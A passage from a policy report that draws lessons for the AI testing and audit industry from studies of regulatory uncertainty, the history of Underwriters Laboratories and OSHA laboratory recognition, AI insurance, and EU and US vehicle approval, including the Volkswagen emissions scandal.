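Stern measured approval time rather than investment, and her data left out devices that companies abandoned before approval. Her closest evidence on investment is about which firms go first. Among makers of cardiovascular devices, small independent firms accounted for 7% to 17% of the pioneers and 14% to 23% of the followers, depending on how she treated firms that larger companies later bought. We would expect this gap if the extra delay discourages firms with little money. However, the gap was only weakly significant under two of her three definitions and not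 significant under the third, and small firms might avoid pioneering because inventing a new type of device is expensive.

### Renewable energy laws that might not last

Many American states require electricity suppliers to get a set share of their power from renewable sources. Such a mandate should encourage companies to build wind and solar farms, but only if they expect it to last, because a wind farm is expensive to move and much of its value may depend on the mandate. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, asked whether similar mandates led to less construction in states with a record of reversing their energy laws.

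Fabrizio could not directly observe how likely investors thought a repeal was, so she used whether a state had repealed an earlier energy law as a proxy. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states passed laws to restructure their electricity industries, and eight later repealed them. An investor might reasonably suspect that a state that had reversed one major energy law would reverse another.

*Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Fabrizio 2011), a presentation of the research, compares annual additions of renewable capacity before and after states adopted a mandate, using figures for 1990 to 2010. In states that had not previously repealed restructuring, average additions rose from 28 to 204 megawatts, an increase of 176. In states that had, they rose from 45 to 108 megawatts, an increase of 63, which is 64% smaller.

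The difference remained after Fabrizio controlled for electricity prices, population, political support for renewable energy and other factors. Her main model implies that the factor by which a mandate multiplies investment was about 74% lower in states with a repeal, with a margin of error from roughly 42% to 88%.

Fabrizio also measured how much renewable power each state still needed to meet its own mandate. Companies normally built more when the state needed more, but this response was about nine-tenths smaller in states with an earlier repeal. Companies in those states still responded just as strongly to unmet demand in the surrounding region, which didn't depend on the state's own law. This makes it less likely that the states were simply bad places to build. By the same logic, a repeal in one country would be less of a risk to an AI tester with customers in several.

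The study's main weakness is the small number of states behind the comparison. Fabrizio's counts imply that only six states had both a mandate and an earlier repeal, against 21 with a mandate and no repeal. Something else about those six could have put investors off, such as trouble in their electricity markets. Two checks partly address this concern. Fabrizio looked for other relevant differences between the groups and found none. She also predicted repeals from features of state government, such as whether voters elect the utility commissioners, and got similar results.

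In *Uncertainty and Innovation in Renewable Energy*, Bettarelli, Furceri and colleagues studied 81 economies from 1976 to 2020 and found that increases in economic and policy uncertainty led to a lasting fall in new green energy patents. The fall was larger during recessions and periods of financial stress. Their measure covers many kinds of uncertainty, so the results can't isolate the effect of a particular unsettled rule.

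### Why a missing rule and a doubtful rule have different effects

Waiting has an option value when a rule is missing because the investor expects one to appear, but doubt about whether the government will withdraw an existing rule may have no end date.

Suppose a laboratory costs $10 million to build and earns $2 million a year for as long as a law requires developers to buy its tests. If the law is certain to stay in force forever, that income is worth $20 million at an interest rate of 10%, and the laboratory is a good investment. If there is a 10% chance each year that legislators will repeal the law, the income is worth only $9 million, which is less than the laboratory costs, so it isn't worth building. Waiting a year doesn't help, because the chance of repeal will be the same next year. A clearer test method wouldn't help either, unless it also raised the laboratory's income or made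 repeal less likely.

Some laws become less likely to be overturned as they age, because more people come to depend on them. Investors might therefore wait to see whether a law survives its first election or court challenge. But a postponement can make investors doubt the next deadline too, which is one reason the EU's delays to its AI rules matter.

The two problems also have different remedies. Regulators can fix a missing rule by publishing one, as the FDA did for stents. When firms doubt that a rule will last, the government needs to commit to keeping it. Fabrizio suggests procedures that make a policy harder to change, or public investment that would lose value if the government abandoned the policy. She adds that a government that can't make a credible promise could build the power plants itself. For AI testing, the nearest equivalent is a public testing institute such as UK AISI, although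 a government can also cut the institute's budget.

### Internet providers and two modem standards

In 1997, two incompatible standards for 56K modems were competing to provide faster dial-up internet access. Customers got the higher speed only if their internet provider's equipment matched their modem. In *Coordination versus Differentiation in a Standards War*, Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman (2006) studied which standard American internet providers chose before the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, set a common one in 1998.

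A provider was less likely to adopt a technology if more of its local competitors had adopted it. This fits Rysman's model, in which strong competition leads firms to avoid their rivals' standard.

Neighbouring firms often face the same conditions, which makes it hard to show that one firm's choice caused another's. Here, however, shared conditions should make the finding more convincing. If one technology happened to suit an area, providers there would have tended to choose it together, which would hide the pattern the researchers found.

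A more serious limitation for this report is that the study doesn't estimate how much more providers would have invested under a single standard. It explains which technology they chose, and every provider that adopted either one was willing to invest before the standard was settled. *Coordination costs and standard setting*, a companion study, argues that the usual model of a standards war is misleading in this case and examines how market events and the international negotiations influenced each other.

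Competing AI testers may likewise fail to agree on a method without help from a standards body, a government or a large customer. But the modem case gives little reason to think they would refuse to invest in the meantime.

### Standards and regulation in uncertain markets

The studies so far each concern one industry. Blind, Petersen and Riillo (2017), in *The Impact of Standards and Regulation on Innovation in Uncertain Markets*, used the German part of a large European survey of innovation in firms to study how formal standards and government regulation affect innovation efficiency. Innovation efficiency is roughly how much innovation a firm achieves for the resources it puts in. They expected the effects to depend on how uncertain the firm's market is.

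In markets with little uncertainty, formal standards were associated with lower innovation efficiency and regulation with higher efficiency. In very uncertain markets, the results were reversed. In the researchers' explanation, regulators often know less than firms about a new technology, so early regulation may fit it badly, and established firms may also bend rules in their own favour.

Because the market for AI testing is clearly uncertain, this result is a reason to be careful about putting detailed test methods into law, but not a reason to avoid legislation altogether. A law could require developers to buy an independent test and leave the method to a standards body that can revise it more easily.

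The evidence is less direct than in the other studies. The researchers compared firms that reported different conditions in a survey, rather than tracking what happened when a particular rule changed. Firms that struggle to innovate may also be more likely to notice standards and regulations, or to blame them. An efficient firm doesn't necessarily invest more, since it may achieve the same results with less money.

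### How far the results apply to testing firms

| Study | What was unsettled | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | The regulator had not published its criteria | Time to approval | 41% shorter after publication |
| Fabrizio | The state might withdraw its mandate | New renewable capacity | Increase after a mandate was 64% smaller in states with an earlier repeal |
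| Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman | Two incompatible standards competed | Which standard internet providers chose | Providers tended to avoid their local rivals' choice |
| Blind, Petersen and Riillo | The firm's market was uncertain | Innovation efficiency | Standards did better than regulation in very uncertain markets |

The first two effects are large, but we can't compare them directly because one is a length of time and the other an amount of construction. Only Fabrizio measured investment, and she studied a rule that might be withdrawn. The best evidence on a missing standard, from Stern, shows that the lack of a standard slows firms down, but not how many firms gave up.

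In both cases, the law also guaranteed some demand. Device makers needed FDA approval before they could sell anything, and electricity suppliers had to buy renewable power while the mandate lasted. The studies therefore show that unsettled rules can matter a great deal when the law guarantees demand, but not that settling the rules would create customers where the law requires nothing. They are a better guide to Illinois's compulsory audits than to California's voluntary scheme.

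Fabrizio's estimate is probably too high for most AI testing firms, because much of their capacity is easier to reuse than a wind farm, which is hard to sell outside the power industry. The estimate may be closer for spending on a private test set or an accreditation that depends on one law.

We would also have to assume that unsettled rules affect testers and the companies they test in the same way, which is doubtful. If a regulator keeps asking a device maker for more evidence, the maker loses time and money, but the laboratory that runs the extra tests gains work. Clear criteria could reduce the number of tests per product but encourage more companies to develop products that need testing. We can't determine from Stern's data which effect would be larger for a laboratory.

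More recent research has not filled this gap. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, explains that until recently the claim that delays under the EU's medical device rules reduce innovation rested largely on what companies reported. It describes two contributions from 2026, an economic model in which a slow conformity assessment uses up part of a device's patent life and a survey of European manufacturers. Both concern device makers, and neither measures how much the notified bodies that assess the devices invest in staff or facilities.

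## Electrical testing: insurers paid for a laboratory before the standards existed

Statistical studies of unsettled rules don't cover testers, so the best evidence on why people build laboratories comes from industry histories. American electrical testing offers two cases. In the 1890s, fire insurers paid for a laboratory before anyone had agreed what it should test for. In the 1970s and 1980s, test standards existed and federal rules called for tested equipment, but new laboratories struggled to enter the market because the government had no procedure for deciding which were competent.

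### The Chicago fair and a $350 laboratory

Fire insurers had suffered enormous losses even before electricity. In 1872, a fire in Boston destroyed 776 buildings and caused $73.5 million of damage. Electric lighting, which businesses began to install in the early 1880s, added a cause of fire that few people understood. William Merrill, who had studied electrical engineering at MIT, inspected wiring for the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers. He proposed that the board test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but the board turned him down.

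Builders of the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago ran miles of wiring through halls made of plaster and jute. In 1892 Chicago insurers considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds, according to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories. They brought in Merrill to inspect the wiring and exhibits, and issued the policies at least partly because of his work.

Manufacturers at the fair asked Merrill how they could show that their equipment was safe. In 1894, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, he opened a laboratory above a fire station with modest support from two regional insurers' organisations and $350 of equipment. That is roughly $13,000 in today's money. His first report, that March, was on an asbestos paper whose maker claimed it was fireproof and non-absorbent. Merrill confirmed that it was fireproof but rejected the claim that it was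 non-absorbent.

The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). The table shows its growth, using figures from that history and from *A Symbol of Safety* (Brearley, 1923), whose copyright UL held.

| Date | Staff and premises | Work | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1894 | Merrill, a helper and a clerk in one room | First test report | Regional insurers' groups, with backing from some manufacturers |
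| 1895 | A small team in the same room | 75 tests on a budget of $3,000 | The same groups, plus an allowance from the National Board of Fire Underwriters |
| 1903–04 | A new three-storey fireproof building | Electrical equipment, gas generators, sprinklers and fire doors | A larger grant from the National Board |
| 1916 | 45,000 square feet in Chicago | A typical test took a month, and about half of products passed | Manufacturers' fees from 1917, after UL separated its finances from the National Board |
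| 1922–23 | About 200 staff inside and 250 inspectors outside | 50 million labels a month | Manufacturers' fees |

The average test in 1895 cost $40, or about $1,500 today. The laboratory's budget for the year, a little over $100,000 in today's money, would pay for less than half of the cheapest AI audit that Brundage and colleagues describe. It was therefore much easier than it is now to start a laboratory and see whether anyone found its reports useful.

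### The standards came later

There were already too many rules for electricity when Merrill opened his laboratory. According to PASS National, the United States had more than five nationally recognised electrical standards by the end of the nineteenth century, which it calls a nightmare for manufacturers, electricians, insurers and consumers. A joint conference of the interested organisations then worked out a common set of rules, which became the National Electrical Code of 1897.

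The code mainly covers how to install wiring in a building. An electrician can use it to choose the right size of wire, but a laboratory also needs a procedure for testing a switch or a lamp socket. UL had to develop many such procedures itself. According to Brady's *129 Years*, it published its first standard in 1903, nine years after its first test. The laboratory came first, then a national installation code, and then UL's own product standards.

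The same thing happened with tests of building materials. In 1910 UL began testing how columns behave in a fire, and it published its main findings in 1919. A year later, its curve for the temperature of a test furnace over time became an American standard. UL had built a furnace for these tests with a huge hydraulic ram on top, which pressed down on each column as it was heated. Brearley puts the cost at "many thousands of dollars". The theory of irreversible investment suggests that a firm should put off buying such specialised equipment.

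UL could take the risk because the insurers who funded it also decided which results to accept. An insurer could immediately use a report on a column to help set a building's premium, so the report was valuable even if a standards committee later chose another method. UL therefore faced much less risk than the laboratory for method A in the earlier example, at least while its main funders were also its main audience.

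UL also limited its risk by growing slowly. Merrill wrote in 1923 that UL had added no department or equipment until the need was clear. Its first instruments were cheap and could measure almost any electrical device, so a new standard would not have made them useless.

Disagreement among experts sometimes increased the demand for testing. In the 1890s, manufacturers began selling crude generators that made acetylene gas for lighting, and some exploded. Insurers in Chicago, Boston and Atlanta each had the generators studied, and the reports contradicted one another. The National Board responded by concentrating the testing in Chicago. Brearley names disagreement among supposed experts as one reason UL grew, since someone had to settle the disputes.

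The National Board's involvement also helped with the free-rider problem. If one insurer had funded the laboratory alone, its competitors could have used the findings for free. Through the Board, insurers could share the cost. Merrill later put the industry's total contribution at a quarter of a million dollars.

### How the label spread

Standards did matter for the laboratory's later growth. In 1906 UL started a label service, which combined a laboratory test with regular factory inspections. Inspectors needed written requirements to check thousands of factories in the same way. UL was issuing 50 million labels a year by 1915 and 50 million a month by 1922. These figures aren't comparable with the 75 tests of 1895, because one test could lead to millions of labels, but they show how large the market had become.

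Cities and states gradually wrote the National Electrical Code into their own rules. To judge a fitting's safety, an inspector could look for an Underwriters Laboratories (UL) label instead of testing it. But early building codes were often poorly enforced, and UL describes developers who ignored them out of haste and greed. Pressure from insurers therefore remained important.

Dealers came to want the label too. Brearley describes a 1922 auction in Brooklyn at which a batch of electrical receptacles sold for $10 a hundred after the auctioneer said they were approved. When the buyer found that UL had not listed them, the auctioneer put them up again, and the highest bid was $4. This was a single sale, described in a book that UL had an interest in promoting, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the label's value. But it shows why a manufacturer might pay for a test that no law required.

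The causal order is fairly clear. Insurers with losses at stake funded a laboratory, which did not need a settled standard to begin. The laboratory then helped write the standards, and the standards helped it sell testing on a large scale.

Groups with losses at stake do not always fund a laboratory. The Boston insurers faced similar fires and declined to fund one. Merrill complained that life insurers had set up no laboratories to certify milk or drinking water, and that railways had spent nothing comparable on laboratories to prevent accidents. Unlike these groups, the Chicago insurers had an immediate decision to make about a large and unfamiliar risk.

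We also can't tell how much money UL saved its funders. American fire losses rose from $350 million in 1906 to $521 million in 1922, according to UL (2019). Prices also rose sharply and there was more property to burn, so losses might have been even higher without the laboratory. The insurers evidently kept paying even though the national totals didn't show that testing worked.

### A federal rule that favoured two laboratories

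By 1970 UL dominated American electrical testing. That year Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). One of the agency's early rules accepted electrical equipment for workplaces if a "nationally recognized testing laboratory" had approved it. The rule gave two examples, UL and Factory Mutual, which also had roots in fire insurance. Other laboratories could qualify in principle, but OSHA had no working procedure for recognising them.

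Leonard Frier ran MET, a small testing company in Baltimore, and wanted to compete with UL. Compliance Engineering's *Lenny and Goliath* (1995) tells the story largely from his side. OSHA published a procedure in 1973, received more than 130 comments, many of them critical, and moved to revoke it. MET applied for recognition anyway in 1974. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, complained to OSHA twice in the following years, without result.

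MET sued in 1982, and OSHA agreed to write a new rule by March 1984 but missed the deadline. In the meantime, OSHA admitted that it had effectively created a "duopoly" and that it had failed to implement the earlier procedure partly because of the cost to the agency. MET sued again in 1987, and a judge ordered OSHA to finish within 120 days. The new rule, issued in April 1988, created the Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory (NRTL) programme.

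MET received its recognition on 16 May 1989 (OSHA, 1996), fifteen years after it first applied. It had one employee working on product certification at the time and 25 by 1992. MET is only one company, but its growth is unusually direct evidence that a testing firm hired people once it knew how to qualify.

This case isolates one of the things that AI testing lacks, a rule for establishing competence. MET had no way to show the government that it was competent to do the work, but UL's test standards were already in wide use, federal rules had created demand for testing, and access was easy because manufacturers sent in samples.

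The missing procedure may have held back MET more than testing as a whole, since manufacturers could still go to UL. We would need figures on total testing before and after 1988 to know whether capacity grew or customers just switched laboratories. Compliance Engineering reports that costs fell and waiting times improved, which would suggest that the new laboratories added useful capacity. But it gives no figures for either, and its account clearly favors MET.

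Like OSHA's early rule, the Illinois law on AI audits leaves open who decides whether a tester is competent. If no authority takes on that role, developers may choose the best-known testers simply because they are the least likely to be challenged. New testers would then find it hard to enter the market, even though the law had created customers.

### How recognition works

OSHA assesses a laboratory's independence, facilities, equipment, staff training, written procedures and quality controls. The laboratory must also inspect factories where it certifies products and have a way to handle appeals. Once recognised, it can approve products only from approved sites and under the test standards OSHA has listed for it. OSHA explains that each laboratory has its own registered mark, which it lets manufacturers put on the products it has certified. UL's mark therefore has no special status in the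 programme.

Recognition lasts for five years, and OSHA tries to audit each laboratory annually. There were 21 recognised laboratories in November 2024, according to OSHA's *Definition and Requirements for a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2024). About three organisations apply each year, and OSHA usually rejects two before assessing them. In April 2025, OSHA (2025) announced a preliminary finding in favour of another laboratory, so the total may have changed.

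Recognition itself is fairly cheap, but building a laboratory good enough to pass costs more. OSHA estimates that a first application takes 160 hours of work. OSHA (2024) puts the programme's yearly cost to laboratories and applicants, largely fees, at $767,736. That averages about $32,000 for each of the 24 organisations OSHA expects to take part.

Competition developed slowly. OSHA had recognized more than ten laboratories by 1995, but UL still held at least 80% of the market for certifying electrical appliances and similar equipment, and well over 90% for components. This may be partly because OSHA temporarily recognized UL and Factory Mutual without making them meet the new requirements. The exemption was supposed to last five years, but OSHA extended it, and MET had to sue a third time before the agency finished reviewing UL in 1995.

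The exemption was valuable because standards kept changing. UL could use a new or revised standard immediately, while MET first had to get OSHA's permission, which could take months or years. Courts had held in several cases that manufacturers should follow the latest standards, so MET feared that its customers would go back to UL while it waited.

A laboratory's recognition is still tied to named standards. In February 2026, OSHA deleted some test standards from the programme's list and changed what several laboratories could certify (*Modification to the List of Appropriate NRTL Program Test Standards*, 2026). A similar scheme for AI would need a much faster way to add and remove tests. Otherwise, a laboratory might have permission to run only tests that the newest models had made useless.

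UL responded to competition by investing more. During the 1990s, laboratories from Germany, Japan, Korea and Canada obtained American recognition for their own marks, often while testing to standards UL had written. Published standards had helped these competitors, because a new laboratory could use them instead of persuading customers to accept its own. UL's board then backed an expansion abroad that eventually produced 24 subsidiaries. By 2016, UL had 13,000 employees.

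Brundage and colleagues note that a handful of large firms still dominate product testing, partly because they can spread the cost of equipment, field engineers and accreditation over many kinds of product. New firms appear every year, usually to test for a narrow risk in a new type of product. The researchers conclude from this history that enough demand can eventually produce qualified testers, but that regulation has often been needed to make every manufacturer participate.

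### Why AI is harder to test than a lamp

UL's engineers could heat, drop or short-circuit a product and expect an identical one to behave in much the same way. They could also repeat the test the next year. An AI model, however, may have been trained on a benchmark's questions, and small changes in wording can alter its response. Two competent laboratories are therefore more likely to disagree about a model than about an electrical product, even when they try to follow the same method.

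Electrical technology kept changing. In 1923 the New York Times reported that UL's electrical department might receive a thousand new devices a year. But each design usually stayed in production long enough to justify a month-long test, and inspectors could visit the factory to check that later units matched the sample. An AI developer, by contrast, can change a model in a day without changing its name. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks.

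A laboratory may also miss hazards that its funders aren't looking for. Fire insurers paid UL to study fire, and its early tests helped make asbestos, which resists fire, popular in houses and schools. Asbestos later turned out to kill people who inhaled its fibres. If insurers fund AI testing, they will probably concentrate on the losses that their policies cover, which may not be the ones that worry governments most.

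Fire losses were also relatively easy to insure, because fires were common enough for insurers to compare buildings and adjust prices, and most fires damaged only a small part of what an insurer covered. Insurers have far less experience with claims caused by AI. The worst outcomes, such as a pathogen built with a model's help, could cost more than any insurer could pay. An insurer whose losses stop at the policy limit has little financial reason to fund tests for damage beyond it.

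### AI insurers and AIUC-1

The closest current counterpart to Merrill's laboratory is the AI Underwriting Company, a start-up that announced $15 million of initial funding in July 2025. It combines a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, with independent audits against it and insurance for losses the agents cause. Its investors backed a private standard before public bodies had settled on one. As with the early UL, the organisation that wants the test results also helps decide what counts as a good result.

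The two ventures differ in who paid at the start. The Chicago insurers already covered buildings that might burn down, so better information was immediately worth money to them. The AI Underwriting Company's investors are betting that businesses will buy a fairly new kind of insurance. Their $15 million would pay for only about fifteen audits of a frontier developer at the second of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels. It is therefore better suited to testing products that businesses build with AI than to auditing the developers of the underlying models.

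Brundage and colleagues report that by January 2026 some established insurers had begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their general policies, while others had started to sell cover specifically for it. Exclusions often need government approval, which can take time. Until it is clear who will pay for a loss, an insurer may not know whether it has a reason to fund testing.

If general policies did exclude AI, a business that wanted cover would need to buy it specially, and the insurer might charge less for a tested system. That would give the business a reason to choose audited models and developers a reason to pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues forecast that insurance will work roughly this way, mainly for the ordinary risks of using AI and much less for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Two of the paper's contributors work for the AI Underwriting Company and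 another for UL Solutions, a testing business that grew out of UL, and both firms could profit if the forecast came true.

The insurers of 1892 also had more bargaining power than AI insurers have now. The fair's organisers tightened inspections and strengthened the fire service after the insurers threatened to refuse cover. An AI developer can usually release a model without asking an insurer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could require the frontier developers they buy from to carry explicit cover for AI risks.

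## Vehicle testing: similar rules, but third-party approval only where the law asks for it

Car makers in Europe and the United States must meet detailed government standards for brakes, lights, crash protection and exhaust fumes. The two sets of rules differ, but both are specific enough for a laboratory to test a car against them. According to ETSC's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*, a European authority must approve a new model before the maker can sell it, whereas an American maker certifies its own cars without needing an authority's approval. This suggests that a settled standard is not enough to create an industry of third-party approval.

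### Approval before sale in Europe

A new car model must meet more than 70 requirements, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) sets out the current procedure, called type approval:

1. The maker applies to the approval authority of one member state. If that authority refuses, the maker can't take the same model to another.
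2. The maker supplies a technical file and gives the authority and its testers any access to the car's software that they consider necessary.
3. A technical service tests vehicles that represent the model. Technical services are organisations that an authority has designated for this work, such as Germany's TÜV companies. They may test in their own laboratories or supervise tests in the maker's.
4. If the model passes, the authority signs a certificate that is valid across the EU. The maker then signs a separate certificate for each car, stating that it matches the approved model.
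5. The authority checks production from time to time, normally at least once every three years. The maker must report changes to the design, and the authority decides whether they call for new tests.

The maker pays for approval, but the cost per car is small. The European Commission's *Additional analysis to complement the impact assessment* (2016) put this cost at €5 to €15 for models sold in large numbers, or about 0.05% of makers' turnover. It also counted about 250 technical services.

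For some requirements, a maker can use its own accredited laboratory instead of a third-party tester, as long as the laboratory takes no part in designing or building the cars.

### Self-certification in the United States

Under the American vehicle safety act of 1966, the regulator, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), writes the standards, and the maker certifies that each car meets them. This is self-certification, which means a product can go on sale without outside approval.

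The maker doesn't even have to run the official test. NHTSA (2020) explains that the test procedures in its standards apply to the agency's own checks, and that makers needn't design vehicles that can be tested that way. A maker does need a reasonable basis for certifying a vehicle, and it may hire a laboratory to provide that basis. In a letter from the 1990s, NHTSA told one company that it could certify a vehicle after a laboratory informally reported a pass, without waiting for the written report.

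NHTSA tests some vehicles and parts after they go on sale. Contractors do all of this work, and NHTSA gives them step-by-step instructions, check sheets and a standard format for recording data. NHTSA's *Compliance Test Laboratories* lists one contractor that tests only for the brake fluid standard and another only for the motorcycle helmet standard. The agency must keep a five-year testing plan, but the statute (reproduced on OMB.report) lets it change its priorities at any time. A laboratory that invests in equipment for one standard therefore has no guarantee of government work, even if the standard never changes.

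Under American exhaust rules, by contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must certify a vehicle model before sale, but the maker runs the tests itself, with no outside witness. The EPA then repeats about 15% of the tests, choosing some at random and others because they look risky, according to the European Court of Auditors.

| | EU type approval | US safety rules | US exhaust rules |
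|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the test before sale | A technical service, or the maker under its supervision | The maker, or a laboratory it chooses to hire | The maker |
| Who pays for that test | The maker | The maker | The maker |
| Who signs | The national approval authority | The maker | The EPA |
| Outside approval needed before sale | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third-party tester normally needed before sale | Yes | No | No |

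A government can thus require official approval without creating much work for third-party testers. An AI law that had developers submit their own test results to an agency would be closer to the American exhaust rules than to European type approval.

The safety standards have been useful even with self-certification. NHTSA estimates that they saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). Seat belts account for more than half of that total, however, and they did far more good once states let police fine people for not wearing them. We can't tell from the estimate whether third-party approval would have saved more lives.

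### How much of the European industry comes from type approval

TÜV companies are large businesses, but type approval explains only part of their growth. They began in the nineteenth century as associations for inspecting steam boilers, and many European drivers know them mainly for the regular roadworthiness inspections that every car must pass.

By a rough estimate, inspections bring in far more money than type approval. Europe had about 257 million passenger cars in 2016. Assuming, for illustration, that each had a €50 inspection every two years, drivers would pay about €6.4 billion a year. Type approval at €15 a car would bring in €225 million if makers sold 15 million cars. Many countries let ordinary garages do the inspections, so the testing companies don't collect all of that money. Still, a company with inspection stations across a country has a steady income, trained engineers and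 a known name before it tests any new models.

Most American states don't require regular safety inspections, and those that do usually license local garages to do them. American testing companies therefore lacked income from inspections as well as from type approval.

We can't directly compare the size of the two testing industries. NHTSA's list covers laboratories that have worked for the agency, but not those that work only for makers, and the number of European technical services is a poor guide to how much laboratory equipment they own. The European Court of Auditors reports that a European Parliament inquiry found most type-approval testing was done in the makers' own laboratories. Makers could rehearse a test many times before inviting a technical service to the final one. European law created steady work for independent engineers but much less need for independent laboratories.

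If AI developers also insist on testing on their own premises, a law requiring audits could lead firms to hire auditors without leading anyone to build an independent testing facility.

Makers could also choose which country to apply to for approval. Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands issued a third of the 5,229 approvals that the European Commission counted for 2004 to 2009, although each country's share of EU vehicle production rounded to zero. Germany issued 23% of the approvals and built 33% of the vehicles. The Commission suggested that some countries may have built up more expertise than others, or that makers may have gone to the most lenient authorities, but it had no data to distinguish between these explanations.

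### Crash ratings

A third kind of vehicle testing happens without an application from the maker, and the law doesn't require cars to pass. NHTSA started the New Car Assessment Program in 1979, using public money to crash cars and publish the results. Its frontal test was at 35 miles per hour, above the 30 required by law, so buyers could compare cars that had all met the legal minimum. Cars now get one to five stars. PolicyRisk, a reference site, says the ratings strongly influence buyers and designers, though it gives no figures.

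American car insurers pay for a separate programme at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, much as fire insurers once paid for Merrill's laboratory. In Europe, governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups back Euro NCAP, which published its first ratings in 1997. Sales of the Rover 100, a small car with an old design, collapsed after it did badly in that first round, and Rover soon stopped making it.

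The rating bodies regularly make their tests harder, because the stars don't help anyone choose a car if almost every new one gets five. Euro NCAP now revises its procedures every three years, with changes in 2023 and 2026 and more planned for 2029. This schedule lets a laboratory estimate how long new equipment will earn money before a revision makes it obsolete. The laboratory also has less reason to delay buying equipment, because it knows the next procedure and when it starts.

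Makers can also prepare for a published crash test in ways that do little for safety elsewhere. In 2012 the insurers' institute added a crash in which only the driver's-side edge of the car's front hits a barrier. Makers strengthened their cars and scores improved. In 2016 the institute ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with top marks for the driver's side, and only one did equally well. The institute responded by rating the passenger side too.

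A similar programme for AI could start without a law if a government or a group of insurers were willing to pay. Crash testers can buy a car from a dealer and take it apart, but testers of a closed AI model would have to either limit themselves to what ordinary users can see or persuade the developer to give them more access.

### How Volkswagen passed a settled test

In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting its diesel cars with software to cheat emissions tests. Volkswagen then admitted that 11 million cars worldwide had it. The software detected when a car was in a laboratory test and turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the car emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, than the law allowed.

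The European laboratory test had been in use since 1990. A car ran on rollers for 20 minutes, following a fixed pattern of speeds at a controlled temperature and humidity. These rules helped laboratories get comparable results, but they also made the test easy for software to recognise.

Many carmakers took advantage of the test without using a secret device. According to the European Court of Auditors, they exploited flexibility in the rules on tyre pressure, test weight, brake adjustment and when to change gear. Official carbon dioxide emissions from new cars fell by almost 31% between 2001 and 2016, but emissions on the road fell by only an estimated 9%. When national authorities retested diesel cars after the scandal, almost all the recent models exceeded the nitrogen oxide limits on the road, some by more than ten times.

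In 2011, the Commission's own research centre reported a large gap between laboratory and road emissions, and officials started work on a road test. The road test became part of type approval only after the scandal had sped up the legislation. Until then, technical services were still paid to run a laboratory test that officials knew was misleading. A settled standard can therefore keep a testing industry in business after the test has stopped measuring what people care about.

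The American system also failed to catch the cheating before sale, and the affected cars went back to the 2009 model year. The first strong evidence came from outside both approval systems. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, put portable instruments in a few diesel cars, drove them on ordinary roads, and published the results in 2014. The researchers had no official status as testers, but they had access to the cars and funding for the work.

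Punishment was much heavier in the United States than in the EU. Volkswagen agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal fine and a $1.45 billion civil penalty, on top of repairs, buybacks and payments to environmental programmes. By February 2019, no EU member state had fined a carmaker for breaking the type-approval rules, although some had imposed penalties under other laws.

### What Europe changed

The EU replaced its laboratory test with a longer, more varied one and added a test on public roads. The road test seems to have helped. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car on sale in Germany had met a temporary road limit of 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Earlier cars built to the Euro 6 standard had averaged about 450 on the road, although the laboratory limit was 80. But the road test excludes very cold weather and aggressive driving, so makers could still design cars to do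 well only under the conditions it covers.

Regulation 2018/858 dealt mainly with the testers and with checks after sale. An authority can designate a technical service for at most five years at a time and must inspect it at least every 30 months. When an authority assesses a new service itself, instead of relying on an accreditation body, officials from the Commission and at least two other member states take part. If a test allows a range of conditions, the technical service can pick any value in that range, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare for one setting. The Commission can also test cars itself, and if it hires a technical service, it can't use the one that ran the original approval test.

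The Commission had proposed that makers stop paying technical services directly and instead pay the authorities, which would pass the fees on. DieselNet's *EU reaches agreement to strengthen vehicle type approval system* reports that negotiators dropped this proposal in December 2017. Makers still choose and pay their testers, an arrangement that researchers have linked to lenient results at emissions inspection stations.

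New legal duties also created some demand for testing. Each country must now test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new ones registered, with a minimum of five a year. In countries that do more than five tests, at least a fifth of the required tests must cover emissions. For 15 million registrations a year, that is about 375 vehicles across the EU. The European Commission had estimated that testing 130 vehicles a year itself would cost €8.7 million including equipment and staff, or about €67,000 each. At that price, the required tests would cost roughly €25 million a year. The Commission had expected member states to spend €182 million on such checks.

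The Commission's research centre enlarged its laboratories and hired and trained staff so that it could test 40 to 50 models a year. It had a new duty, a budget and an agreed method, so we can't tell which contributed most to this expansion. Independent groups get much less help from the law, which lets authorities use results from "recognised third parties" with an interest in safety or the environment but provides no fees for their work. The European Court of Auditors warned that cost could keep such groups out, since one set of portable equipment cost about €80,000, excluding experts and cars. California's voluntary scheme for AI testers has a similar weakness.

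Vehicle rules are still changing. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying technical requirements and testing procedures for motor vehicles (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). European technical services have stayed in business through many such revisions because manufacturers need approval under whichever version of the rules is in force.

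### What else differed between the two regions

The comparison is good evidence that detailed standards don't lead to third-party approval by themselves. The United States has had such standards for more than half a century, and manufacturers still certify their own vehicles. But two regions are a very small sample, and the approval rules weren't the only difference between them.

American makers face a greater threat of lawsuits. When the consultancy CSES reviewed type approval for the Commission, it found no support in Europe for switching to self-certification. People expected the switch to bring more uncertainty, more checks after sale, a higher risk of litigation and expensive insurance. The threat of lawsuits gives American makers a reason to test carefully, and sometimes to pay an independent laboratory for evidence they could use in court. AI developers might buy voluntary audits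 for the same reason if courts often held them liable for harm.

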